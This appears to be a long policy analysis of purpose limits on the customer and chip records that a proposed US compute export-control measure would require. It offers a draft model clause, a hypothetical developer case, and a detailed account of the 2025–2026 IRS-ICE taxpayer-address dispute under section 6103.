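| Position on derivative use | None | None for companies |
| Deletion date | None, only a two-year minimum | None |
| Notice | Appears only in a definition | None |
| Log and outside audit | None for officials' access | Congress and its auditors may ask for the files, but nobody has to keep a log |
| Penalties and right to sue | Penalties for companies that break the rule | The same, and most ordinary court review is unavailable |

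The U.S. Department of Commerce proposal defines a customer identification programme as one that sets out, among other things, how the provider will notify customers about the disclosure of their information. The detailed requirements don't include this notice, so a provider could have met all of them without notifying customers. A provider that wilfully broke the rule could have faced a fine of up to $1 million, and an individual up to 20 years in prison. The proposal sets no penalty for an official who misused a customer's file.

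The proposal would also have rewarded some disclosure. The Secretary could have exempted providers with good security practices from the identity checks, based partly on how far they voluntarily gave the police forensic information about identified malicious cyber activity. Encouraging such help is reasonable, and the proposal required it to be lawful, but a provider hoping for an exemption would have had a reason to agree to police requests that it could lawfully refuse.

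The June text from Huizenga mentions confidentiality only for later improvements to the security mechanisms, where the Secretary must "prioritize mitigation of confidentiality and cybersecurity risk". The clause on the register contains no such duty. A provision near the end applies two sections of the export statute to the whole measure, so the register would fall under the secrecy and sharing clause that the U.S. Code already applies to the monthly reports, and under the section that removes most judicial review. The text also provides that nothing in it directs the Secretary to limit other agencies' enforcement powers under any law, so the IRS's summons and the Treasury's demands would not change.

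Commerce could fill some of the gaps by committing itself in regulations to a deletion date and a log of transfers. The Secretary would have to propose regulations within 270 days of enactment, or around the end of September 2027 if the bill becomes law in late December 2026. The Secretary would also have to consult privacy experts and ask for comments on how companies should share information securely. Commerce couldn't override another agency's statutory powers by regulation, and a later Secretary could withdraw the commitments.

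*US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (Korea Times, 2026) reported in November that the Senate's version of the defence bill already included the act, so negotiators may not have started from Huizenga's text. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* reports minimal changes, so a new purpose limit is unlikely.

The Constitution probably won't supply the missing parts, because Lu's privacy argument for encrypted content may not extend to usage figures. She recommends narrow monitoring based on objective measures such as processing power and training time. That would keep the most intrusive material out of the records, but a tax office could still use those measures.

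Congress has written some of these parts into law before, but the ones in the U.S. chemical weapons law protect companies only against improper publication. The SWIFT agreement has more of the eight parts.

### A model clause

The following draft puts the eight parts into nine paragraphs. It borrows its structure mainly from EU competition law and the Australian app law.

1. A "compute record" is a customer file, chip location or run log that a person keeps or reports only because of this Act. Every copy that a government agency obtains under this Act is also a compute record.
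2. Officials may use customer files to enforce export controls and sanctions, chip locations to enforce export controls, and run logs to identify training above the reporting threshold. They may not use compute records for anything else.
3. An agency may give a compute record only to another agency that needs it for a purpose in paragraph 2. This section binds the recipient. No other law that lets an agency or litigant demand or share information applies to compute records.
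4. No court or agency may rely on a compute record, or on evidence found through one, in any other matter. If a customer shows that an official on the other side has seen the record, that side must prove an independent source.
5. A federal judge may lift paragraphs 2 to 4 for one named customer. The applicant must show specific facts suggesting a crime that carries ten years in prison or more, and that investigators could not reasonably find the evidence without the record.
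6. Holders must delete a compute record within two years after the account closes or the chip leaves the site, unless an open case under paragraph 2 or 5 needs it.
7. An agency that receives a record under paragraph 3 or 5 must tell the customer within 90 days. A judge may delay the notice by up to a year at a time.
8. Agencies must log every search, with the official's name and reason. The Government Accountability Office must audit the logs each year and publish the number of searches by agency and purpose.
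9. An official who knowingly breaks this section commits a crime. The customer may sue the United States for its losses or $10,000, whichever is greater, whatever the export statute says about judicial review.

Paragraph 2 follows the Digital Markets Act in matching each record to its own uses. The list includes sanctions because a customer's owners matter to the Treasury's sanctions office in much the same way as they do to Commerce. Someone who thinks Commerce and the Treasury should keep separate files can delete "sanctions" without affecting the rest.

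Paragraph 4 is stricter than the Spanish banks ruling, for the reason given above about tax and immigration officers. It places the first burden on the customer because otherwise every defendant could demand proof of an independent source, and investigators would have to account for the origin of all their evidence in ordinary cases. The log in paragraph 8 is therefore essential, because a customer will rarely have any other way to show who saw its file.

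### Larkfield under the clause

Most of the invented developer's problems change only a little, because the clause leaves ordinary business records alone.

| Who is asking | What they want | Result under the clause |
|---|---|---|
| Export investigators | Whether Larkfield's ultimate parent is Chinese | Allowed |
| The Treasury's sanctions office | Larkfield's owners and log-in addresses | Allowed |
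| Chicago's tax office | Log-in addresses, to tax the $3.6 million rental | Refused; the city can ask Larkfield where its staff work |
| The IRS, auditing the cloud company | Chip deliveries to Johor | Refused by Commerce; the IRS can summon the company's invoices |
| The newspaper suing for copyright | The run log | Available while the cloud company keeps it for billing |

Chicago would lose the most. The cloud company holds Larkfield's log-in addresses only because the remote-access rule gives it a reason to check the reseller's customers, so its copy is a compute record and the city can't subpoena it. The reseller's file is in Singapore, where neither the clause nor most American subpoenas apply. Chicago would be in the same position as before the rule existed, which is the aim of paragraph 1.

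The newspaper is barely affected. Once the cloud company no longer needed the run log for billing, the newspaper would have to ask Larkfield for Larkfield's own documents. Commerce wouldn't have a copy, because Larkfield's job of at most 5 × 10²⁴ operations would fall below a reporting threshold of 10²⁵.

The investor fraud is a harder case. An export official who sees that the register lists fewer chips in Johor than the cloud company has claimed can't simply call the prosecutors, but Commerce can take the two numbers to a judge under paragraph 5. The judge would probably approve the request, because wire fraud carries up to 20 years in prison and prosecutors would have had no reason to look without the register. The delay might be a few days. The example also shows that the draft's ten-year threshold is weak, because American law sets long maximum sentences for so many offences that the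 threshold covers more than it seems to. A closed list of crimes, like Singapore's seven categories, would be tighter, though legislators could easily add to it.

An informal tip is even harder to detect. An analyst at Commerce might mention to a friend at the IRS that Larkfield trains its models abroad while claiming the research credit. The IRS then opens an audit and summons Larkfield's engineering notes through its usual process. Commerce has transferred no record, so paragraph 7 requires no notice. The search log shows that the analyst opened the file, but Larkfield wouldn't ask for the log unless it already suspected something. Auditors checking the log might notice if the analyst had no reason to open the file. Otherwise the tip would work, as it probably would under any of the rules described here.

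The clause also doesn't stop officials from choosing customers by their politics, as long as they look only for export offences. The published counts would show nothing unusual, since the stated purpose would be export control every time. To detect this, an auditor would have to compare the customers named in the log with those the officials passed over.

A later Congress could also open compute records, as it opened the census files in 1942. Only records that companies and agencies had already deleted under paragraph 6 would be out of its reach.

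## US tax-return secrecy and the immigration data dispute of 2025 and 2026

The draft clause has never been tested in practice, but the United States has had a similar rule for tax returns for fifty years. That rule, Section 6103 of the Internal Revenue Code, contains most of the parts that a purpose-binding rule needs. In February 2025 immigration officials began asking for hundreds of thousands of tax records, and courts were still hearing the resulting lawsuits in autumn 2026.

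### The law Congress wrote after Watergate

Until 1976 the president and his officials largely decided who could see tax returns, so taxpayers' privacy depended on those officials' restraint. In September 1972 John Dean, President Nixon's counsel, gave IRS commissioner Johnnie Walters a list of several hundred supporters of Nixon's election opponent and asked him to investigate them. Walters locked the list in his safe. A few months later Nixon signed an order letting the Agriculture Department read farmers' returns to compile statistics, and he withdrew it only after protests.

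The Tax Reform Act of 1976 took away most of that discretion. The Internal Revenue Code's *Confidentiality and disclosure of returns and return information* now bars federal employees from disclosing a return, or information about one, unless the tax code authorises it. The ban has many exceptions, including some for state tax offices and benefit agencies, but only Congress can add one.

For crimes unrelated to tax, prosecutors can get a person's whole return if a federal judge approves. They don't need a judge's approval for "return information other than taxpayer return information", which roughly means what the IRS learned from somebody other than the taxpayer. Immigration officials used this exception, section 6103(i)(2).

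Other provisions support the ban. The IRS has to record most requests and disclosures, and a congressional committee publishes yearly totals. An agency that receives tax information has to protect it, and after use must return it or make it undisclosable. The Internal Revenue Code's *Unauthorized disclosure of information* makes wilful disclosure a crime punishable by up to five years in prison. Taxpayers can sue for $1,000 per unlawful disclosure, or more if they can prove a larger loss, according to ProPublica's *The Trump DOJ Quietly Intervened to Ink a Huge Payout*.

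Courts have generally refused to exclude evidence merely because officials obtained it in breach of section 6103. The IRS also normally doesn't have to tell a taxpayer about an unlawful disclosure until someone faces criminal charges or discipline for it.

### Three requests for addresses

Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the Homeland Security agency that finds and deports people, made three requests in five months. The table follows the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's account in *Center for Taxpayer Rights v. Internal Revenue Service* (2025).

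| Date in 2025 | People covered | What ICE wanted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | About 700,000 | Addresses, Social Security numbers, relatives and IP information | The IRS refused |
| Mid-June | Over 7 million | Tax information on ICE's "full alien population" | The IRS refused |
| 27 June | About 1.28 million | Last known addresses | The IRS sent about 47,000 on 7 August |

Between the first two requests, on 7 April, the Treasury and Homeland Security secretaries signed an agreement on how ICE should request taxpayer information. Its fairly careful terms required ICE to supply each person's name and address, the tax years concerned, the date of the removal order and the names of the officers on the case. The IRS would check each request and return any that did not meet the requirements. The main crime under investigation would be staying in the country more than 90 days after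 a final removal order.

ICE's June request for data on 7 million people met few of these terms. An ICE official wrote that the primary goal was to add the most recent addresses to the agency's data. That purpose fits section 6103(i)(2) poorly, because the section covers criminal cases and deportation is a civil process.

When the third request arrived, IRS staff were waiting for approval from the lawyer who had handled the previous refusal, identified in court records as A.D. A Treasury official told them to get approval from a different lawyer, who gave it the same day. *The IRS Is Building a Vast System* (Asher-Schapiro, 2025) reports that Andrew De Mello, the IRS's chief counsel, lost that job two days after refusing to hand over the 7 million addresses.

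The IRS then matched ICE's list against its own files by computer. If a name and taxpayer number agreed, the program returned the person's last known address without comparing it with the one ICE had supplied. It checked only that ICE's address field contained a five- or nine-digit number, which it treated as a postal code. The Treasury's tax inspectorate found that entries reading "no address provided" had passed because 99999 followed them, and that a five-digit house number could also pass (TIGTA's *The IRS Provided Addresses for Nearly 47,000 Persons* (2026)).

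For people without a taxpayer number, the program was too strict. It rejected a match if ICE had "AVE" and the IRS had "AVE." with a full stop.

An IRS review in November 2023 had also found problems with ICE's data security, and ICE missed three deadlines for reporting how it would fix them. In July 2025 ICE sent a plan without completion dates and said it advised staff not to receive tax information directly, and the IRS sent it the addresses a few weeks later.

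### What a requesting agency must already know

Under section 6103(i)(2), the head of an agency, its inspector general or certain Justice Department officials must make the request in writing and state:

- the taxpayer's name and address;
- the tax years concerned;
- the law under which the agency is investigating;
- the specific reasons why the information is, or may be, relevant.

The IRS may then give the information only to officers "personally and directly engaged" in the case, who may use it only for that case.

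For example, an agent might be investigating a man who ignored a removal order issued in 2024. The agent knows his old address in Denver, finds that he has moved, and asks the IRS for the address on his latest return to help show that he is still in the country. The agent has to know something about the man before the IRS supplies anything, and the request concerns one person who is under investigation.

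The challengers, who included immigrant groups, trade unions and a tax-advice charity, argued that a request for only an address was invalid. They reasoned that the law can't be a way of finding an address if the agency making the request must supply it. The IRS had long agreed, and its manual called address-only requests invalid. The tax code has a separate provision for locating fugitives, which requires a court order.

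The legislative history gives them some support. In 1978 Congress added the clause that exempts a taxpayer's "identity" from the stricter protection. A Senate report explained that the IRS needed to attach a name and address to other information it was sending. In 1982 a conference report stated that identity details should keep the stricter protection unless an agency also requested other information.

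The government relied on the wording of the clause, under which a taxpayer's identity "shall not be treated as taxpayer return information". The code defines identity as including a mailing address, so an agency can submit an old address and receive a new one. The government could also cite a 1981 Senate report that assumed officials could already use the exception to get the current addresses of men who had broken the draft-registration law.

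The government also defended the scale of the request. Its lawyers argued that an officer could be personally engaged in an investigation "that starts with a high-level view of agency data", and that the IRS could rely on ICE's assurance that the officer was. They denied that there was any new policy to challenge, according to Shaw's *IRS Has No Tax Data Sharing ‘Policy,’ Government Tells Court*.

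The government has the stronger argument about addresses, because the 1978 clause doesn't contain the limit that the 1982 report describes. Its argument about personal engagement is much weaker, because ICE had named one employee for all 1.28 million cases, and spending one minute on each would take that person more than ten years of full-time work.

### Two appeals and an admission

The courts eventually accepted the government's reading of the clause and rejected what the IRS had done with it.

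In May 2025 a federal judge in Washington refused to block the agreement. On 21 November another judge in the same court, Colleen Kollar-Kotelly, found the August transfer itself unlawful on several grounds. The IRS had not confirmed that ICE's addresses belonged to the taxpayers, and ICE had not specified the tax years. ICE's stated reason for wanting the addresses was circular, because it amounted to saying that it was conducting an investigation. She also noted that ICE already had both the date of a removal order and the current date, if comparing them was enough to prove the offence.

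The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia suspended the policy and ordered the IRS to notify it within 48 hours of any new request from Homeland Security under the exception, and at least 72 hours before any disclosure. The challengers had asked for the data already sent to be destroyed. The court instead ordered the Treasury to make ICE restrict access to the data and, after use, return it or make it undisclosable.

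On 5 February 2026 a federal court in Massachusetts went further and barred ICE and Homeland Security from viewing or using the addresses, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Updates on Litigation over the IRS-ICE Information-Sharing Agreement* (2026). Six days later the IRS admitted that it had answered some requests with incomplete or insufficient addresses. It had provided 47,289 addresses in total and had matched 42,695 of them (90.3 percent) by taxpayer number. It estimated that fewer than 5 percent of the entries, or under 2,400 people, were potentially incomplete.

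Those figures count different failures. The program never compared ICE's entry with the IRS's own records for 42,695 addresses, while the entry itself looked defective in at most about 2,400 cases. On 26 February, Kollar-Kotelly wrote that the IRS had broken the tax code about 42,695 times (Bramwell, in *Judge Says IRS ‘Violated the IRC Approximately 42,695 Times’*).

Two days earlier, the federal appeals court in Washington had decided the challenge to the agreement. In *Centro de Trabajadores Unidos v. Bessent*, Judge Edwards (2026) wrote for a unanimous panel that the law allowed the IRS to disclose an address alone in answer to a valid request. But he added that "not any random address will suffice", because the agency must know that the address is the taxpayer's. The panel did not rule on the August transfer, because these challengers had contested only the agreement's wording.

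On 8 September a different panel of the same court ruled on the transfer and kept Kollar-Kotelly's injunction in place. It found that the matching procedure probably broke the law by not requiring the taxpayer's address and by not limiting disclosure to officers working on each case. Judge Cornelia Pillard called the missing address the most egregious violation, according to The Straits Times' *IRS under Trump unlawfully shared taxpayer info with immigration authorities, court rules* (2026). She called the complaint that the injunction hampered law enforcement "a gripe with Congress, not the court".

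The two appeal rulings are compatible. ICE can still ask for addresses, but it has to prepare a proper request for each person. A thousand officers with 47 genuine criminal investigations each could lawfully obtain about as many addresses as ICE received in August 2025. The law makes this slow and expensive, and a named officer would be answerable for each request.

The government's appeal against the Massachusetts order was apparently still undecided in early December. *1st Circ. Skeptical Of Legal Basis For IRS-ICE Data Sharing* (Manganis, 2026) reports that at a hearing on 7 October the judges repeatedly suggested the government's reading could let it target nearly anyone's returns. *Federal Appeals Court Blocks IRS Data Sharing With ICE* (MundoNow, 2026) reports that Homeland Security has said it will continue to use "all available legal tools" to find people with removal orders.

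Homeland Security and ICE have also sought the taxpayer numbers that the IRS issues to people without Social Security numbers through contracts with private companies. TaxProf Blog's *The IRS Provided Addresses for Nearly 47,000 Persons to ICE* (2026) notes criticism that this is a way around the court orders. Section 6103 protects the IRS's copy of a taxpayer number but generally not a copy that a customer gave to a bank or landlord.

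### Whether people stopped filing

Officials have long worried that sharing tax records would discourage people from filing. In 1982 the Treasury's general counsel warned that publicity about a plan to share addresses with the draft-registration agency would affect people's willingness to give the IRS information.

The best-known forecast of how the present dispute would affect tax revenue came from the Budget Lab at Yale, a research centre, in April 2025. It used an estimate that undocumented immigrants had paid about $66 billion in federal taxes in 2023, and assumed that some would stop filing or move into undeclared work. It projected a loss of about $25 billion in 2026 and $313 billion over ten years, with a range from $147 billion to $479 billion. The range is wide because the Budget Lab had to assume how many people would react. Members of Congress who supported the challengers also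 predicted harm to revenue, telling the appeals court that the sharing "threatens federal government revenues" (Bloomberg Government's *Democrats Push Appeals Court to Keep IRS Data-Sharing Block* (2026)).

Kollar-Kotelly's ruling contains little evidence of how people actually behaved. That evidence comes from the Center for Taxpayer Rights, the charity that brought the case, which runs a clinic for people on low incomes. In 2025 the Center held a tenth as many events as the year before. Its cases for immigrants with IRS-issued taxpayer numbers fell from 14 to one, and it spent nearly 10 percent of the clinic's operating budget on extra outreach.

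The judge accepted this as evidence of harm to the Center, which was enough to let it sue. The figures are weak evidence about tax revenue. They come from a party to the case, which submitted them in August, so they may compare part of one year with the whole of another. They also measure visits to a clinic, and people who avoided it might still have filed. Immigrants also had other reasons to stay at home in 2025.

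Total revenue wouldn't settle the question either. A $25 billion loss would be about half a percent of what the federal government collects, and a good or bad year for wages can easily hide that. Employers also withhold tax from many undocumented workers' pay. If an employer withholds $3,000 from a worker who owes $2,200, and the worker is too frightened to file, the government keeps an extra $800. The losses would come mainly from the self-employed and from people who switch to cash jobs.

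A better test would compare returns filed with IRS-issued taxpayer numbers against other returns in the same counties, much as Alsan and Yang compared households under Secure Communities. It would still need to account for a July 2025 tax law that ended the child tax credit for families in which neither parent has a Social Security number, which gave some of them less reason to file in 2026.

The next filing season will be even harder to interpret, because the IRS has added a citizenship question to the individual tax return for the first time. Lucero (2026) reported the change on 4 December in *IRS Adds Citizenship Query To Form 1040 Despite Pushback*. The answer would probably have more protection than an address, because the taxpayer supplies it and it isn't part of the "identity" that Congress exempted in 1978. ICE would then need a judge's approval to get it for a criminal case, though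 frightened filers are unlikely to know that.

### What compute customers would lack

Section 6103 lists what a request for tax records must contain, and IRS lawyers blocked ICE's two broadest requests by showing what was missing. The third request went ahead after Treasury officials found a lawyer who would approve it. The matching program then rejected or failed to match most of the 1.28 million entries, so bad data did more than legal review to keep the number of matches down to 47,000.

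ICE had the addresses for 15 weeks before a judge found the transfer unlawful, and for almost six months before another judge barred it from using them. It is unclear whether ICE acted on any of them in that time. TIGTA later reported that Homeland Security and ICE had promised not to use the data while the lawsuits continued, and that the IRS said it had sent nothing more under the agreement.

The statute therefore failed to prevent this reuse, but it gave people a way to stop more of it. They may also have a claim for damages. At $1,000 each, 42,695 unlawful disclosures would cost the government about $43 million. The government could argue that it made a good-faith mistake about what section 6103 allows, which the tax code excuses, and the February ruling on addresses would support that defence. The defence would be much weaker for later disclosures, because the September panel wrote that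 the IRS was "now on notice twice over" (FedScoop's *Appeals court keeps block on IRS from sharing taxpayer data with ICE*).

If ICE asked the Commerce Department for the file on every cloud customer with a foreign founder, a Commerce lawyer who wanted to refuse would have little to cite except the words "case-by-case", because the export statute has no equivalent of the tax code's list of permitted disclosures.

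A lawsuit would probably fail early, because Commerce's export controls are mostly exempt from the kind of court review that Kollar-Kotelly's injunction rests on. Without a lawsuit, the public might never learn what had happened. In the IRS case, the account of how Treasury officials bypassed A.D. comes from emails that the judge made the IRS produce.

The IRS has a strong duty to keep records, but in June 2026 the inspectorate reported that the agency couldn't readily identify all its agreements to share tax information (TIGTA, *The IRS Cannot Readily Identify All Federal Tax Information Data-Sharing Agreements*, 2026). The IRS agreed to fix this. Commerce may be in a worse position because it has no such duty for company records.

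The dispute also shows a gap in the draft clause for compute records. Paragraph 3, on transfers between agencies, doesn't specify what a request must contain, so one analyst could ask for every customer file at once. The paragraph should borrow the tax code's list and require a written request that names the customer, the investigation and the officer working on it.

The 90-day notice in paragraph 7 is also too slow for bulk transfers. Under that rule, the people whose addresses the IRS sent to ICE might not have heard until 5 November 2025, three months after ICE received the addresses. The 72-hour warning to the court that Kollar-Kotelly required is a better model, because it gives a judge time to stop the transfer.
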